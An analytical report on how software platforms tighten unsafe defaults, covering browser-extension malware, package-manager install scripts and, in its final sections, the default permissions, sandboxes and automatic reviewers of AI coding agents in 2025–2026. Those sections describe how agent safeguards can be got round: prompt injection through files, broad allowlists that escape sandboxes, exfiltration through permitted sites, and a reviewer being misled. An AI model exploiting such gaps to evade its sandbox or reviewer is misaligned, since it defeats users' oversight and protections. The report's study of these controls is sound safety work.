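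| Reason for concern | Total users | Average users per extension |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 280 million | 27,000 |
| Broken store rules | 63 million | 4,000 |
| Security flaws | 3 million | 16,000 |

The total of 346 million counts someone with three such extensions three times, so it is not the number of different people. The extensions with malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. One of them, TeleApp, stayed there for eight and a half years. Users didn't spot the problem either, since they rated extensions with malware about as highly as harmless ones.

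Google responded that less than 1 percent of extensions contained malware, according to Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’*. The share is about 4 percent in the data Hsu and colleagues collected. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Google was describing the store at one moment and the researchers counted every extension removed over almost three years.

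The reviewers also missed copies of extensions they had already rejected. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot tools that shared the same background code. Google removed three of them for breaking its rules, each in a different month. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) collected 366,617 extensions over four years and found 17,021 still in the store that closely resembled ones Google had taken down. It concluded that 86 percent of rule-breaking extensions were identical or extremely similar to earlier removals.

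More recent cases suggest that bundled code can still get past a store's checks. In July 2025 the security company Koi Security exposed 18 malicious extensions, all with "Verified" badges, according to Tech.co's *Don’t Let Your Staff Download These Browser Extensions*. Chipp.in's *Security researchers discovered malicious Chrome extensions* puts their combined installs at more than 2.3 million. In June 2026 Microsoft removed 119 extensions from its Edge browser store. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions*, reports that the developers had hidden malware in images and fonts, and that people had downloaded the extensions 2.6 million times since 2021.

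### Manifest V3 and the incidents of 2026

EFF's prediction about data theft has held up well. In February 2026, ThaiCERT's *Over 300 Chrome Extensions Found Secretly Harvesting User Data* reported on a group of extensions with 37.4 million downloads. At least 153 of them began sending browsing history and searches immediately after installation. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* counts 287 that transmitted browsing history or pages of search results.

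In October, *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026) described 319 extensions with 13.4 million users that hijacked searches and collected referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users* (Arntz, 2026) explains that the operators sent the searches through their own servers and could read them.

An extension can collect users' data without remote code. Microsoft (2026) analysed one that posed as the AI search service Perplexity and used Chrome's setting for changing the default search engine to redirect everything typed in the address bar. Some extensions disclose in their privacy policies that they share data with others, but few users read them. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026) describes 82 such extensions, with more than 6.5 million users.

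The ban on remote code has gaps as well. 7AI's *CRXfiltrate* (2026) found 48 extensions for Chrome, Edge and Firefox that removed two protections from every site the user visited, then ran code chosen by an outside server in the user's logged-in tabs. Chrome no longer ran V2 extensions by then, so any of the 48 that still worked in Chrome must have used V3. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025), a study of extensions that pose as AI tools, had already concluded that attackers had adapted to V3.

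Google's security argument for V3 holds in a narrower form. V3 rules out the easiest way to change an extension after review and gives Google clear grounds to remove extensions that attempt it. It would not have stopped the attack on Cyberhaven, because the malicious code was in the update itself. The large numbers from 2026 show that a great deal of abuse was still possible after the switch to V3. Nobody has comparable counts from before and after the switch, so the numbers don't show that V3 failed to reduce abuse.

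Fears that Manifest V3 would weaken ad blockers now look overstated for ordinary use. In 2025, Lukic and Papadopoulos, at Goethe University Frankfurt, compared the V2 and V3 versions of several blockers and found no significant loss in blocking ads or trackers. Their comparison provides little evidence about the advanced controls that some uBlock Origin users lost, or about how quickly a blocker can respond when websites change their methods.

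### Why one owner still needed years

Unlike piped installers, Chrome extensions have a single owner, yet Google took ten times as long over V3 as over the 2014 store rule.

Much of the difference comes from how much work each change required of developers. An honest developer could satisfy the 2014 rule by moving an extension to the store, and users would notice nothing. V3 required developers to rewrite their extensions. Hsu and colleagues report that nearly 62 percent of extensions still used V2 in July 2023, almost five years after V3 was announced. They also found that 60 percent of the extensions in the store had never received an update, so many developers were unlikely to rewrite theirs.

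Google's advertising business made this harder. Few people would have defended letting extensions download secret code, but V3 combined a ban on it with a change that weakened popular ad blockers. That gave people who might have accepted the ban a good reason to fight V3. Google could probably have introduced the ban sooner without the ad-blocking change. The two are separable, since Mozilla adopted V3 in Firefox but kept the older method of blocking requests.

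### The record

The record lists five practices separately. The serious incidents in the first three columns are the widespread unwanted installations that Google and Mozilla described when announcing their changes. "By" and empty cells mean the same as in the earlier records. The last cell for Chrome's store rule is empty because developers and administrators can still install extensions from elsewhere.

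| Date | Extensions from outside the store (Chrome on Windows) | Unsigned extensions (Firefox) | Inline installation (Chrome) | Remotely hosted code (Chrome) | Access to all requested sites (Chrome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common use | By November 2013 | By February 2015 | By August 2015 | By October 2018 | By October 2018 |
| First public warning | By November 2013 | By February 2015 | By August 2015 | By October 2018 | By October 2018 |
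| First serious incident | By November 2013 | By February 2015 | By August 2015 | By February 2021 (The Great Suspender) | By October 2018 |
| First opt-in defence | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October 2018 (Chrome 70) |
| Change of default | May 2014 | December 2015 (Firefox 43) | August 2015 for deceptive sites, September 2018 for all | By mid-2025 (rollout from October 2024) | Not by 2025 |
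| Removal of the old behaviour | | August 2016 (Firefox 48, standard and beta versions) | September 2018 | By mid-2025 | |

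## How long tightening took and what brought it about

Of the 18 defaults with known dates in the four ecosystems, the companies and projects in charge had tightened 12 by 5 December 2026 and left six unchanged.

In the table, "?" means an unknown date and a dash means the change had not happened. Most dates are the earliest firm ones, so the events may be older. Where a default changed in stages, the table uses the stage that reached ordinary users. The last column gives the number of years until the default changed, counted both from the earliest date in the row and from the first serious incident. A plus sign means the default had not changed when last checked, which was mid-2026 for pip, the start of 2025 for Chrome's site access and December 2026 for the rest.

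| Practice | Common use | First warning | First serious incident | First opt-in defence | Change of default | Old behaviour removed | Lag from earliest date / incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piped install scripts | Jul 2016 | Apr 2016 | Jan 2021 | Apr 2021 | – | – | 10.7+ / 5.9+ |
| Scam commands pasted into Mac Terminal | ? | Jun 2024 | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | Mar 2026 | – | 1.8 / 0.6 |
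| npm install scripts | Jan 2016 | Jan 2015 | Jul 2018 | Mar 2016 | Jul 2026 | – | 11.4 / 8.0 |
| pnpm install scripts | Jan 2025 | Jan 2015 | Jan 2025 | ? | Jan 2025 | – | 10.0 / 0.0 |
| Python source packages | 2012 | 2012 | ? | ? | – | – | 14.0+ / ? |
| npm publishing with a password alone | Mar 2016 | ? | Jul 2018 | Oct 2017 | Dec 2025 | ? | 9.8 / 7.4 |
| PyPI publishing with a password alone | 2012 | ? | ? | 2019 | Jan 2024 | Jan 2024 | 11.5 / ? |
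| npm tokens that skip the second factor | Jul 2018 | Mar 2016 | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Oct 2025 | – | 9.6 / 0.8 |
| New releases installed at once (pnpm) | Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 | Apr 2026 | – | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| Unfiltered system calls (Docker) | Jun 2015 | ? | ? | ? | Feb 2016 | – | 0.7 / ? |
| Container root as host root (Docker) | Jun 2015 | Jun 2015 | May 2018 | Feb 2016 | – | – | 11.5+ / 8.6+ |
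| Unsigned images (Docker) | Jun 2015 | ? | May 2018 | 2015 | – | – | 11.5+ / 8.6+ |
| Pods without limits (Kubernetes) | 2023 | ? | ? | Apr 2021 | – | – | 5.7+ / ? |
| Extensions from outside the store (Chrome) | Nov 2013 | Nov 2013 | Nov 2013 | ? | May 2014 | – | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Unsigned extensions (Firefox) | Feb 2015 | Feb 2015 | Feb 2015 | ? | Dec 2015 | Aug 2016 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| Inline installation (Chrome) | Aug 2015 | Aug 2015 | Aug 2015 | ? | Sep 2018 | Sep 2018 | 3.1 / 3.1 |
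| Remotely hosted code (Chrome) | Oct 2018 | Oct 2018 | Feb 2021 | ? | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 | 6.7 / 4.3 |
| Access to all requested sites (Chrome) | Oct 2018 | Oct 2018 | Oct 2018 | Oct 2018 | – | – | 6.3+ / 6.3+ |

### One change, six lags

npm's install scripts have the best-documented dates, and the delay can be almost any length depending on where the count starts.

| Starting event | Date | Lag to npm 12 (8 July 2026) |
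|---|---|---|
| Demonstration package rimrafall | 26 January 2015 | 11.4 years |
| CERT/CC's public warning | 26 March 2016 | 10.3 years |
| Malicious release of eslint-scope | 12 July 2018 | 8.0 years |
| pnpm blocks install scripts | 7 January 2025 | 1.5 years |
| GitHub learns of Shai-Hulud | 14 September 2025 | 297 days |
| Public proposal for the new default | 14 May 2026 | 55 days |

The 297-day figure is accurate but a poor guide to how long the next default will take to tighten. Someone watching npm in July 2018 had good reason to expect the eslint-scope attack, which targeted publishers' tokens, to force a change, but would have waited eight years for it. People can identify the decisive incident only afterward, and counting from the last big attack before a change nearly always gives a short lag.

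A forecaster should therefore start counting the time to tightening from an event that was recognisable when it happened, such as the first documented harm, and keep counting through later incidents that changed nothing.

### From lags to a yearly chance

The hazard rate, which also counts the six practices that never changed, is usually written λ, the Greek letter lambda:

λ = number of changes ÷ total years at risk

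A practice counts as at risk of tightening for as long as its default could still be tightened. Suppose several practices spend a combined 50 years with unsafe defaults, and four of those defaults are tightened. The yearly rate of tightening, λ, is then 4 ÷ 50, or 8 percent. If the rate stays constant, the chance that a given default is tightened within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). For two years that is 1 − e^(−0.16), or about 15 percent. Doubling 8 percent gives 16, which is slightly too high because a default that changes in the first year can't change again in the second.

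The lags in the table, measured from the earliest date, total about 127 years and include 12 changes, which gives a hazard rate of 9.4 percent a year. At that rate, a practice has a 17 percent chance of changing within two years and a 38 percent chance within five. Leaving out the six unchanged practices would remove 60 of those years and raise the rate to 18 percent.

Counting from the first serious incident also gives a higher rate. Of the fourteen practices for which that incident has a date, ten changed in a combined 56 years, or 18 percent a year. But part of the increase comes from how the dates were recorded. For three of the browser changes, the first firm date for the harm is the announcement in which Google or Mozilla also presented the remedy, so the count starts after the decision. Without those three, the rate is 14 percent a year.

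### How far to trust the rate

Twelve changes is a small count, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 17 percent a year even if the changes were independent of one another.

The changes were not independent. When Shai-Hulud struck in September 2025, four of the npm and pnpm practices in the table still had their old defaults, and all four changed within ten months. Six practices elsewhere also had their old defaults, and only one of them, pasting into Mac Terminal, changed, in response to a different kind of attack. Across the whole table, defaults changed at a rate of about 6 percent a year before Shai-Hulud and about 60 percent a year afterwards. The second figure is a poor basis for extrapolation because it rests on five changes in eight practice-years at risk, over a period that stands out only in hindsight. But the pattern does show that defaults tend to change in bursts,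 and that a burst in one ecosystem can leave others unaffected.

This burst was larger than the table shows. In June 2026, GitHub also changed its build service so that a standard step no longer fetches a stranger's proposed code in the situations attackers most often exploited. It applied the fix to older versions too, which protected projects that had not upgraded.

The choice of cases probably makes the rate too high. These practices are well known because attacks or arguments drew attention to them, and the sample leaves out obscure unsafe defaults that nobody challenged. Many of the year counts are also too short, because they start at the earliest firm date rather than when the practice began. The ten years counted for pnpm are too many, however, because it did not exist in January 2015.

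What counts as a separate case also matters. Yarn, another tool for installing JavaScript packages, turned install scripts off by default in April 2026. Adding it would count nearly the same decision a third time.

### Who pays for an unsafe default

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His first example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that rejected a customer's complaint about a withdrawal had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

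Anderson concluded that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system does not suffer if it fails. The makers of software platforms have a further reason to neglect security, because they need other developers to write programs for the platform and compulsory security makes that work harder.

npm's refusal in 2016 fits this account well. Stolen passwords would mostly cost the people who installed packages, while blocking scripts would bring npm complaints from package authors. When left-pad disappeared, though, the broken installations were npm's own problem, and it changed its rules within about a week.

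This also explains why the size of an incident is a poor predictor of tightening. Docker kept both of the related defaults after the docker123321 images were downloaded millions of times. pnpm changed its default eight months before Shai-Hulud, after the attack on a single tool, rspack. *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default* (Gooding, 2025) quotes pnpm's maintainer, Zoltan Kochan, as saying that each such incident brought him "a tsunami of requests" to make install scripts harder to run. Shai-Hulud also burdened GitHub, which had to clean up its registry after the attack spread there and worried about losing developers' trust. GitHub later said the attacks had motivated its new security plan for npm.

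### Rivals, breakage and the law

Kochan also argued that pnpm had to block install scripts because Bun already did and would claim to be safer. "I really don't think we have a choice here," he said. Deno, another toolkit for running JavaScript, also blocks them by default. npm was the last of the five tools to block them by default, a year and a half after pnpm.

Competition seems to push challengers toward stricter defaults more than it pushes market leaders. pnpm's users could easily switch to Bun, but npm comes with Node.js, so most people use it without ever choosing it. Kubernetes likewise kept its permissive default although OpenShift, which is built on it, had a stricter one. Rivals can still help a market leader tighten its defaults by showing that users will put up with the change.

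How much each change would break explains more of the differences in speed. Docker's system-call filter, Chrome's store rule and Firefox's signatures required little from most users, and all three became defaults within ten months of the first date in their rows. Chrome's ban on remotely hosted code took almost seven years and came with a change that made developers rewrite their extensions. Docker's user namespaces would disrupt common setups and are still off by default.

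A substitute that is easy to adopt helps mainly by reducing breakage, so the two explanations are hard to separate. It has to be easy for people who already depend on the old behaviour, and user namespaces are not. npm made its change easier to adopt with an allowlist and early warnings. According to Gooding, GitHub also dropped a stricter check on configuration files that would have stopped some projects from upgrading.

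The table provides little evidence on whether having a single owner matters, because 17 of the 18 practices have one. The exception, piped installers, has not changed. Having an owner makes change possible without making it likely, since npm, Docker and Google all had the power to change defaults that they left alone for years.

Regulation is also untested, since no owner is on record as citing a legal requirement as the reason for any of the 12 changes. Anderson's example of the banks suggests that a law could work if it made vendors pay for the harm their defaults allow.

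Together, the cases suggest that **an owner tightens a default when leaving it alone would do the owner more harm than the breakage from tightening it**. Attacks on the owner's service, complaints and rivals increase the harm of leaving it alone, while warnings, exemptions and substitutes reduce the harm from breakage. When tightening breaks almost nothing, owners need little pressure to do it, which is why PyPI could stop late uploads before anyone had abused them. The rule is useful only if someone can estimate both harms before the change, because almost any outcome can be made to fit it afterwards.

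### AutoRun fits

Windows AutoRun and Office macros were not among the 18 cases, so they provide a small test.

Malware had exploited AutoRun for more than a decade before Microsoft switched it off for USB sticks on older versions of Windows, according to The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011). Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, made leaving it on much riskier. Even users who tried to disable AutoRun had trouble, because a setting for doing so did not work properly on Windows XP. Microsoft (2009) admitted the fault and released a correction in February 2009.

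Restricting AutoRun would mostly cause problems for companies whose USB sticks installed software automatically. Microsoft reported that these partners had raised concerns, and it defended AutoRun as a deliberate feature with real uses. Over the next few years, companies that needed automatic starting adopted U3, a technology that makes part of a USB stick look like a CD to Windows. Microsoft's restriction did not apply to CDs, so these sticks could still start software automatically.

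Microsoft first offered the restriction as a download and then as an optional update. On 22 February 2011, 27 months after Conficker appeared, it changed the default by making installation automatic for most people who had automatic updates turned on.

When The Register asked why this had taken so long, Microsoft's Jerry Bryant said the company had waited until "the industry was in agreement with us". As the rule predicts, Microsoft acted after a costly attack and once its partners had an alternative.

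The February update had a large benefit. The Register reports 1.3 million fewer infections on XP and Vista in the three months after it than in the three months before. Monthly infections also fell from about 1.8 million in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011, but that comparison is less useful because the June peak came eight months before the update.

### Office macros fit less well

Macro viruses for Microsoft Word appeared in 1995. The best-known, Melissa, arrived by email on Friday 26 March 1999 and had reached more than 100,000 computers by Monday, according to CERT/CC (1999). One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. CERT/CC advised people to disable macros by default. Word 97 could already warn users before opening a document containing macros, but users could still choose to run the macros.

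Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet for ordinary Office users on 27 July 2022, more than 23 years after Melissa.

The rule explains why tightening took a long time. Macro viruses mostly harmed Microsoft's customers, many of whom also used macros in their daily work and would have blamed Microsoft if their macros had stopped working. The final version of the block let much of that work continue. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, macros still run if the file is in a location the user trusts, a trusted publisher has signed them, or the user had already enabled them in that file.

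But the rule does not explain why Microsoft waited until 2022. Organisations could already switch on the same block, so Microsoft had a version it considered practical. The block was off by default, and Sophos' *Office macro security* says it was awkward to enable, especially for small businesses and home users. Someone applying the rule when that option appeared would probably have predicted the change too early.

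The hazard rate also fits poorly here. At 18 percent a year from the first serious incident, a default would have less than a 2 percent chance of surviving for 23 years. Including AutoRun and Office macros lowers the rate to 15 percent. More likely, practices differ too much for a single rate to fit them all. A default that has survived years of serious incidents is probably harder to change than the average one, so the estimated chance that it will change in the coming year should start below average and rise only if the consequences for its owner have changed.

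### Late more often than cancelled

Microsoft also briefly reversed the macro block. It announced the block on 7 February 2022 (Kellie_msft, *Helping users stay safe*) and added it to a preview version of Office in April. On 7 July Microsoft withdrew it from the main version "based on feedback", according to the notice reproduced in AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft don't give up on this please* (2022). Thirteen days later Microsoft said it would resume the block, with better instructions for users and administrators. Businesses on the slowest update schedule got the block in January 2023, and users of Microsoft Project got it in August 2024. The block does not apply to Office on the Mac.

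Delays like these are common. Google's 2014 store rule came more than four months late, Mozilla repeatedly postponed removing its override for unsigned extensions, and Google's shutdown of older Chrome extensions was delayed by almost two years. Docker undid part of a tightening after five days.

GitHub kept closer to schedule with its recent changes to npm. Version 12 and the first limits on tokens that skip two-factor authentication both arrived by their announced dates, but GitHub had set those dates only a few weeks ahead, which left little time for a delay. The ban on publishing directly with these tokens will be a better test, because GitHub announced it six months ahead, for January 2027.

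None of the 12 tightened defaults in the table had returned to its old setting by December 2026. An announced change is therefore much more likely to be delayed than abandoned, but a delay of a few weeks can still make a forecast wrong. A forecast that Office would be blocking internet macros by default on 15 July 2022 would have been wrong, because the rollout did not restart until twelve days later.

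## The default permissions of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the main coding agents protected their users in different ways. Claude Code could reach nearly everything its user could, but required approval for almost every step. Codex worked inside a sandbox and required approval only to go outside it. The biggest change in 2026 was that Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, began sending most approval requests to an automatic reviewer instead of the user. The limits on what an agent can reach changed much less.

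### What a new user gets

The table shows what each product allowed by default in autumn 2026. The Codex row describes September, and the others describe October and November.

| Product | What a shell command can reach | What goes ahead without a decision | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code | Everything the user can | Reading files, editing files in the project | Automatic reviewer |
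| Claude Code run from a script | Everything the user can | Reading files | A fixed rule, which refuses anything not approved in advance |
| Codex | Files anywhere for reading, the project and temporary folders for writing, no network | Anything within those limits | The user |
| Cursor | Files anywhere for reading, the project and temporary folders for writing, a built-in list of websites | Anything within those limits | Automatic reviewer, then the user if the agent persists |

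All these agents can read private files outside the project, though Claude Code asks the user the first time its file tools try to. Codex relies on blocking network access to keep secrets from leaving. Cursor's network limit is weaker. Its *Run Modes* lists GitHub among the permitted sites, and anyone can open a GitHub account, so a hijacked command might send a stolen password to an attacker's account there.

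### Prompts or a sandbox

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before running commands, except for a few harmless ones such as `echo`, which prints text. In October 2025 Anthropic added an optional sandbox that stopped commands from changing files outside the current folder. It also sent their network traffic through a proxy program that asked the user about each new site.

A year later the sandbox was still off by default. According to Anthropic, it covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it, even when the sandbox is on. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a folder therefore does not stop the agent from reading it with its file tool.

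Codex had stricter limits by the end of 2025. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex could write only to folders the user had approved and had no outgoing network connection by default.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes further restrictions inside those folders. Codex can't change a project's `.git` folder, which holds its history and Git settings. Without that rule, the agent could plant a command there that the user's Git would later run outside the sandbox. Codex also searches a stored index of the web by default instead of opening live pages, which gives attackers fewer chances for prompt injection. For a folder without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo, OpenAI recommends a mode that can't edit anything without approval.

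Cursor introduced its sandbox in version 2.0, in late 2025, at first only for individual plans on Macs. Users had been avoiding prompts by putting programs such as the shell `zsh` on their allowlists, which in effect allowed any command. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose to confine commands instead of building ever more detailed allowlists. With the setting on, commands ran without a prompt but could no longer use the network or write outside the project and the temporary folder.

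### The reviewer takes over

Anthropic released auto mode, which uses an automatic reviewer, as an optional preview for Team customers in late March 2026. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex. Cursor added its own Auto-review on 29 May and called it the "recommended default". A week earlier, Cursor had stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" mode, although an empty allowlist still has the same effect.

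Each company had users who were getting around the prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such a rule lets an agent write any Python program and run it outside the sandbox. Other users switched the protections off altogether. An automatic reviewer gave these people a reason to leave some protection on, because it rarely interrupted them.

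Automatic review removed work, whereas most of the earlier tightenings had added work for users or developers. This helps explain how Anthropic could make it the default less than five months after the first preview without expecting many complaints about interruptions.

### How the reviewers work

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a feature to a program. In auto mode, the agent reads the project and edits most of its files without review. The reviewer normally lets it install packages that the project already lists. If the agent tries to download a script and pipe it into a shell, the reviewer blocks the command and returns the reason, and the agent can look for another way.

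Claude Code's auto mode blocks `curl | bash` by default, even though Anthropic recommends that method for installing Claude Code itself. One company can set the default for an agent, but not for people who paste such commands themselves. Auto mode also normally blocks sending sensitive data to outside sites, deploying software to customers and permanently destroying files that existed before the session.

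The user can clear many of these blocks in the conversation, but only by naming the specific action. "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a repository's history, because it doesn't specify the branch. The reviewer also enforces instructions such as "don't push". It rereads them from the conversation each time, so one can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, which makes a rule in the settings file safer.

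After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. In scripted runs there is no user to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

The companies also give their reviewers different information. When Claude Code itself calls the reviewer, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them can't reach the reviewer directly. A separate check scans that material before the agent reads it. Cursor's reviewer can open files on the user's machine, for example to see what a script does before the agent runs it. That makes a harmful script easier to recognise, but it could also expose the reviewer to text written to mislead it.

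In Codex, the sandbox settles most questions before the optional reviewer is involved. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Reviewed and refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewed and refused, after which the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

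Without the reviewer, the user would have faced 720 prompts. The sandbox also reduces the reviewer's workload, since a product without one has to send many routine commands for review. But Codex's reviewer never checks what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't stop the agent from damaging the project's own files.

Codex users still had to opt in to this arrangement in September. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, lists the user as the default reviewer. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users had to enable Auto-review in the settings before it appeared in the permissions menu, and then select it there.

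### Enterprise customers and scripts

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Anthropic planned to make the same change within about a month for Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through other companies' cloud services.

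The extension came roughly three weeks late. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the default for those groups in September. Anthropic changed the default on 25 September for sessions through outside cloud services, and on 28 September for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Organisations that Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the American law on health data, still start with manual approval, and any administrator can turn auto mode off.

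On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for some scripted runs of Claude Code, including those through outside cloud services, but it reversed the change on 16 October. These runs now start in manual mode. Because nobody is present to approve actions, Claude Code refuses any that need approval unless the user has allowed them in advance. During the 17 days before the reversal, a script whose author had set no permissions could do more than before or afterwards.

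Anthropic announced on 22 October that automatic review would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps, again for Pro, Max and Team customers. It excluded Enterprise customers and promised to email their administrators before switching them. By November, Enterprise customers had the new default in Claude Code but not in the other apps, so any forecast about them needs to specify the product.

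### Smaller changes to reach

Codex version 0.149.0, released on 20 August, removed an approval policy called "untrusted". Under that policy, Codex asked for approval before running any command outside a small set of safe ones, even if the sandbox would have contained it. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, found that Codex now refuses to start if a settings file still contains the old value.

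OpenAI's removal of this policy isn't a tightening under the definition used here, because the policy was always opt-in and sent more commands to the user for approval than the default did. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* nevertheless presents the removal as part of a hardening. People who relied on the policy can instead write rules that require approval for particular commands, or combine a read-only sandbox with the normal policy.

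The other change does count. Vaughan reports that before version 0.150.0, the sandbox on Linux and Windows allowed access to a file path when it could not tell whether the rules permitted access, as could happen with a folder stored on another machine. The new version blocks such paths, as the Mac version already did. A new user with no special settings gets this protection, though some jobs that used to work by accident now fail. The evidence is weaker than for the other changes because Vaughan takes it from another developer's guide.

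Cursor has loosened one limit on what its agent can reach and added an optional one. Its first sandbox blocked all network access, but the current default allows Cursor's built-in list of sites, mostly for downloading packages and developer tools. In October 2026 Cursor added a setting, off by default, that makes the agent ask before reading files outside the project.

A sandbox around shell commands does not limit what a browser agent does on a website where the user is logged in. Claude in Chrome connects Claude to the user's browser. Since 9 October it has asked before browser actions in every VS Code session, including a kind of session that the earlier rule did not cover. This tightened consent, but once the user allows a site for the session, the agent can keep acting there without asking again, even if the user may have a good deal to lose on that site. A few days earlier, Anthropic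 had stopped a project's settings files from turning on the browser connection, so a stranger's project can no longer turn it on for the person who opens it.

### Two readings of the August change

Anthropic presented Claude Code's new default in August as a safety improvement. It could equally look like a loosening, because people now approve far fewer of the agent's actions.

An approved command can still access as much as before, so the change counts as a tightening only if automatic review stops more harm than human approval did. In Anthropic's own experiment, automatic review blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands and paid testers blocked about 14 percent. If those rates held in everyday work, 11 of every 100 dangerous commands would get through instead of 86, and agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before the new default did more harm than the old one.

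Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to let an agent run any code. By June, about half of active users had written their own rules for shell commands, and most of these rules were that broad. This benefit falls outside the definition of tightening, which covers only people who leave their settings alone, but it may be the larger part of the improvement for many users.

One argument for calling the change a loosening is that careful users no longer see most of the prompts. Someone who read every prompt could refuse an action for a reason that appeared nowhere in the conversation, such as knowing that a colleague was still using a folder. Mistakes may also spread more widely, because a trick that gets past one company's automated reviewer could work against many of its customers, whereas people make different mistakes from one another.

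Agents also do more when nobody has to approve each step. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). More work creates more opportunities for harm, but a 25 percent increase is far smaller than an eightfold one.

For shell commands, the first reading is stronger for a typical user if Anthropic's figures are roughly right. For ordinary edits inside the project, the second reading is correct, because those edits used to need a person's approval and no longer do. Version control makes many bad edits reversible, but not if the user runs the altered program before noticing. The record therefore shows that the agent's reach stayed the same, the decider for commands changed, and the rules for project edits loosened. Anyone who forecast only that Claude Code would "tighten its default" in August could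 be judged right or wrong.

### The record

An empty cell means that the default did not change on that axis. Optional features appear because they often come before a new default.

| Date | Product | Change | Effect on default reach | Effect on who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Code | Optional sandbox | | |
| Late 2025 | Cursor 2.0 | Sandbox for commands on Macs, individual plans | Tightened where the setting is on | Fewer commands need the user |
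| By December 2025 | Codex | Writing limited to approved folders, network off | Already in place | |
| March 2026 | Claude Code | Optional automatic review | | |
| April 2026 | Codex | Optional automatic review | | |
| 22 May 2026 | Cursor | "Ask Every Time" closed to new users | | |
| 29 May 2026 | Cursor | Automatic review becomes the recommended default | | User to automatic reviewer |
| 14 August 2026 | Claude Code, Pro, Max and Team | Automatic review by default | | User to automatic reviewer for commands, to nobody for most project edits |
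| 20 August 2026 | Codex | "Untrusted" policy removed | | |
| About late August 2026 | Codex on Linux and Windows | Sandbox blocks paths it cannot evaluate | Tightened | |
| 25 to 28 September 2026 | Claude Code, remaining plans and cloud services | Automatic review by default | | Same as on 14 August |
| 1 October 2026 | Cursor | Optional approval for reading outside the project | | |
| 9 October 2026 | Claude in Chrome, used from VS Code | Asks before browser actions in every session | | Tightened |
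| Last week of October 2026, as announced | Most other Claude apps, Pro, Max and Team | Automatic review by default | | User to automatic reviewer |

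## Human approval, automatic review and sandboxes compared

A permission prompt protects a user only if the person who reads it refuses dangerous actions. An automatic reviewer does the same job, so researchers can test people and automatic reviewers on the same commands and count their mistakes. A sandbox limits what an agent can access without judging each action, so its value depends on what the agent can still access.

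### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts, and that fatigue appeared within weeks. In August 2026 Anthropic put the approval rate at 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, a higher share than people approve. There is stronger evidence of carelessness in Claude Code, where users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual requests. But they may reject a plan because they want a better one, not because it is dangerous.

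Users' settings are stronger evidence, because they show people giving up review altogether. In June 2026, 5 percent of people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43 percent had a rule allowing an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Developers describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48 percent of surveyed practitioners said they read requests carefully, while 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

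Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem much less likely to approve the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67 percent, but the difference was not large enough to be reliable. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice approved actions unread more often than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

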